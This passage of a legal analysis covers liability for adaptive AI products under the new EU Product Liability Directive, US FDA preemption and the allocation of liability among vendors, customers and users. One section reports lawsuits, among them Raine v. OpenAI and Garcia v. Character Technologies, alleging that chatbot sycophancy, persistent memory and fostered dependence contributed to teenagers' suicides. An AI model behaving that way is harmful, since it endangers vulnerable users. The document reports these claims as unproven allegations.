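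A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. It can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part its modification didn't affect. The table applies these rules to a hospital that adapts the dosing program.

| What the hospital does | Likely defendant under the directive |
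|---|---|
| It accepts an update from the vendor | The vendor |
| It trains an adapter through the vendor's tuning service | The vendor, because it authorized the change |
| It copies the weights without permission, substantially retrains them and puts the result into service | The hospital, and also the vendor if the original program was defective |
| It makes a small, unauthorized change that proves harmful | Unclear |

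In the last row, the change isn't substantial, so the hospital doesn't become a manufacturer. The vendor can argue that the defect arose later and outside its control, although its ability to send updates weakens that argument. The patient may have to sue the hospital for negligence instead.

If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose the vendor built the program on another company's defective model and a court awards €100,000. The patient can collect the full €100,000 from the vendor, which can then try to recover some of it from the model's developer. A small software company can agree with the vendor in advance that the vendor won't try to recover money from it, but no contract can limit what either company owes the patient.

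The model's developer has its own defense if the fault lay in the vendor's design or instructions. The vendor can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If the product stays within the vendor's control, that knowledge includes what scientists learn after the sale. Researchers have already published experiments showing that memory can distort a model's answers, so a company that adds memory to a chatbot in 2027 could hardly claim that nobody knew of the problem.

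### How a patient can prove that a variant was defective

The patient still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. For a personalized program, most of the evidence is on the company's servers. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and consider trade secrets, but it can require the company to compile a new document or explain technical records so that others can understand them.

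Under European Union law, a court must presume that a product is defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The law's recitals give a product that lacks legally required logging as an example of breaking a safety rule.

A vendor's position is less clear if it has lawfully deleted a patient's old settings, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The vendor might avoid the presumption for refusing disclosure but trigger the one about logging, and it would also have lost the evidence that could clear it.

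The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Suppose an expert runs both versions of the program on 200 days of a patient's readings. The version that learned from the patient recommends an excessive dose on 30 of those days, and the factory version does so on one. That would be good evidence of a defect in the learned version, even if nobody could explain what caused it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

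### How many countries have adopted the rules

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

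Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's parliament passed the new product liability law in October and that it applies from 9 December. Austria will probably miss the deadline. It consulted the public on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

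A directive doesn't by itself create duties for private companies, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured person can't enforce the directive against a manufacturer. The country's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for being late.

The national laws will also differ on some points. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany mostly keeps it. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption about complex products. The directive doesn't expressly permit this, so courts may have to decide whether it is allowed.

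### A program sold before the deadline that learns afterward

Suppose a company sells the dosing program to three patients in Germany on 1 June 2026. Its risk assessment allows the program to raise a patient's maximum dose by up to 20% as it learns.

Anna's maximum rises by 10% in total and then stays there. Ben's rises by 5% at the start of each month from July and passes the limit with the fourth increase, on 1 October, at 21.6% above the original. Clara's rises by 3% a month and passes the limit with the seventh increase, on 1 January 2027, at 23.0% above the original. The program then stops raising Ben's and Clara's maximums. Excessive doses harm all three patients in spring 2027.

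The directive uses the threshold for a substantial modification in the relevant product safety law. If that law has none, the directive applies a test much like the Blue Guide's: an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type must also alter the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk. Ben's and Clara's programs meet this test, but Anna's stayed within the plan. (The AI Act's own test also excludes changes that the provider planned.)

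Recital 39 describes a substantially modified product as a new product once someone supplies it or puts it into service. Recital 40 adds that if an AI system's continuous learning causes the modification, the product counts as supplied or put into service when the modification is made. On this reading, Clara has had a new product since 1 January 2027, so the new rules apply to her.

| Patient | Learning exceeds the plan | Law that probably applies | End of the 10-year period |
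|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Never | 1985 directive | 1 June 2036 |
| Ben | 1 October 2026 | 1985 directive | 1 June 2036, unless a court treats his modified program as a new product |
| Clara | 1 January 2027 | New directive | 1 January 2037 |

The answer can therefore differ between users who bought the same program on the same day, because each copy learns locally. Ben may have a weaker claim than Clara because his program learned faster. If the company had instead sent every patient the same substantial update in January 2027, all three would probably have come under the new rules.

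The company could dispute Clara's position because recitals can't override articles, and the article on the directive's scope has no rule for modified products. The article on the 10-year period does have one, which suggests that the legislators left it out of the scope article deliberately. Clara could reply that the directive defines placing on the market as a product's *first* supply in the EU. If her modified program is a new product, its first supply can't have come before the modification. Clara's argument seems stronger, but no court has had the chance to test it.

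Which directive applies could decide the case. Under the old directive, the company could dispute whether standalone software was a product. It could also argue that the defect arose from learning after the sale. Anna and Ben would answer that the program was defective from the start because its design allowed dangerous learning, but they would lack the new directive's rights to evidence and its presumptions.

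Under this rule, if the company's first risk assessment had allowed increases of up to 30%, Clara's program would have stayed within the plan and probably under the old law. A company shouldn't rely on such a broad plan, because a plan that allows harmful doses is itself good evidence of a defective design.

The 10-year period in the table is the expiry period, after which a claim is lost even if the person never knew about the defect. It rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A separate limitation period lasts three years from the day the person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. If Clara learned all this in September 2027, she would have until September 2030 to sue. Recital 40 can restart the expiry period, but it has no direct effect on the limitation period.

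To settle any of these dates, the vendor's records must show when each patient's program went beyond its plan.

### What a certificate is worth as a defense

Under no-fault liability, a manufacturer isn't protected just because a certificate shows that it took care. Complying with the law is a defense only if the legal requirement caused the defect. For example, a company would have this defense if an EU rule had forced it to use a dangerous dosing formula, but not if an assessor had approved the company's own formula.

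A certificate can still be useful evidence. If Clara claims that the shared model was dangerous for everyone, test results from the audited version could help the company rebut her. They would do little against a claim that the learning made her own program dangerous, since nobody tested that program. A certificate based on a sample has the same weakness if the sample didn't include her program. Clara also isn't a random patient; she is suing because her program hurt her.

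A certificate of permitted changes would help the company more if it had tested Clara's variant and kept the results. But those records could also hurt the company by showing that her program exceeded its limits for months and nobody stopped it.

In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the Court of Justice decided that a court can treat a device as defective if it belongs to the same group or production series as others with a potential defect. The new directive's recitals keep this idea for products in the same series as one already proved defective. A company that got one certificate for all its variants by arguing that they were essentially the same product would find it awkward to argue in court that Clara's variant had nothing in common with one already proved defective.

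A certificate helps more in a negligence case, where the court considers whether the company took reasonable care. But testing only the shared model might not count as reasonable care if studies had already shown how much adaptation can change its behavior.

The certifier could also face a claim, though auditors aren't on the directive's list of liable businesses. The leading European case concerned breast implants filled with industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had assessed the manufacturer's quality system, not the implants. In 2017, the Court of Justice ruled that such a body has no general duty to inspect devices but must act when evidence suggests a device may not comply. Whether patients can claim from the certifier depends on national law. A certifier that learns one employer's or patient's variant has failed should therefore act on it, even though the certificate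 covers only the process.

### Whether FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

In the United States, a regulator's approval can block a lawsuit. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones or add to them. Manufacturers argue that this law blocks many injury claims, because a jury that finds a design unreasonably dangerous is in effect imposing a state requirement.

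Whether a patient's claims can proceed depends largely on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker with 510(k) clearance because the FDA had mainly compared it with an older device instead of reviewing its safety directly. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval review.

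*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a heart catheter with premarket approval that burst during surgery. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this approval sets federal requirements for the specific device and blocks state claims that would impose different ones. Patients can still bring "parallel" claims, which accuse a manufacturer of breaking a state-law duty that matches a federal requirement. These claims are hard to plead because an earlier decision bars suits based only on a company deceiving the FDA.

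Most AI devices have 510(k) clearance, so *Riegel* doesn't protect their makers. An approved change plan doesn't turn a clearance into premarket approval. If a cleared device harmed a patient after a planned update, the patient could generally still argue that a safer design was possible.

For the few AI devices with premarket approval, the harder question is whether their protection from liability covers changes made under an FDA-approved plan. Such a plan might allow updates only if the model detects at least 85% of cases. No appellate court appears to have decided this question.

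- If the manufacturer releases an update that detects 82%, it has broken the plan. An injured patient may have a parallel claim.
- If the update detects 86%, a patient might argue that a careful company would have required 90%. The manufacturer would reply that this adds to a federal requirement, so *Riegel* blocks the claim.

The manufacturer has a good argument in the second case. The FDA reviewed the plan as part of the approval, and Congress allowed changes consistent with the plan without another submission. *Riegel* involved a device whose label had changed after the first approval, but the FDA had approved those changes separately.

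The argument is weaker for a device that adapts to each patient. In *Riegel*, the Court relied on the fact that a manufacturer must build an approved device with almost no deviation from its specifications. A device that learns is designed to depart from its starting state, and the FDA never saw the patient's version. A court could sensibly bar claims about the limits and tests that the FDA reviewed, while allowing claims about behavior that the plan left open. But a manufacturer would object that approval covers the whole device, including that behavior.

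### Lawsuits over chatbots that remember their users

Chatbots have no comparable federal approval, and several US lawsuits claim that memory or personalization made a chatbot dangerous. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April. They sued for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, to create psychological dependence. They criticize its humanlike mannerisms, its sycophancy and a memory that collected intimate details about their son, among other design choices. They later accused OpenAI of knowingly weakening its safeguards.

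OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It argued that Raine had violated its terms of use, that he had thought about suicide before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Neither side's account is a court finding.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training can become less reliable in long conversations. The statement was about its models in general, not about what happened to Raine.

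Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025, some over deaths and others over psychological harm to survivors. They also list persistent memory among GPT-4o's dangerous features.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot service Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the decision doesn't establish that the app caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a court had decided whether it did.

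| Case | What plaintiffs allege | What the court or company has established |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | Memory and other features made a teenager dependent on ChatGPT | OpenAI denied liability in 2025 |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | Persistent memory and sycophancy caused deaths or psychological harm | The filing of a suit proves none of this |
| *Garcia* | A chatbot's design contributed to a teenager's suicide | A judge let product claims proceed, and the parties then agreed to settle |

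The positions described here come from the filings and rulings named, and any later ones will be in the court dockets. A certifier shouldn't cite any of them as proof that memory caused a death. Even if rerunning the model with and without the stored memories produced very different answers, that wouldn't prove what caused a person's actions.

### Making the developer, the customer or the user pay

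One common argument, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose the hiring vendor can build a bias test for €40,000 and run it on each of 400 adapters for €50, for a total of €60,000. If each employer had to hire its own expert for €2,000, they would pay €800,000 between them. The vendor can test for far less, but it has little reason to do so if only the employers face lawsuits.

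The vendor also decides which adapters to release and can spread the cost of compensation across all its customers. This reasoning resembles the EU directive's emphasis on control. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The main objection to making the vendor liable is that it may not be allowed to see an employer's records and can't always predict what an adapter will learn from them. If it had to pay for every consequence, it might stop offering personalization, even to customers who would have benefited.

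The employer chooses the records, the jobs and the cut-off score. It also makes the hiring decision, so it is already responsible under discrimination law. Making employers pay for harm encourages them to provide good data and question strange results. But small employers may have neither the skill nor the access to test a model they don't host.

US courts are considering whether applicants can sue the vendor as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California decided in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used the software, and in 2025 let the age claims proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates. If the case reaches that question, Workday could point to differences between employers'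 versions to argue that there was no common fault, while applicants could argue that the shared model harmed them all.

The case for making users pay is weakest when somebody else is hurt. A recruiter may have told the assistant to avoid people with career breaks, but the rejected applicant had no control over that instruction. Making users pay can be unfair even when they harm only themselves, because they often can't see everything a chatbot remembers, and some are children. It is fairer to reduce users' compensation when they acted deliberately, such as by entering false symptoms into the dosing program to get a higher dose. The EU directive allows this when the injured person was at fault, but it doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes when a third party contributed to the harm.

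For most adaptations, the company that can test and block a variant should pay first for any harm the variant causes, with a right to recover money from a customer who supplied misleading data or bypassed the company's limits. If a customer takes the weights and retrains them on its own, that customer should pay first. This would give vendors a reason to test variants as well as the audited version, while still letting them offer personalization within limits they had checked.

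EU law doesn't yet do this for the rejected applicant. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, including those about discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and the difficulty of dividing responsibility between companies. In October 2026, lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).
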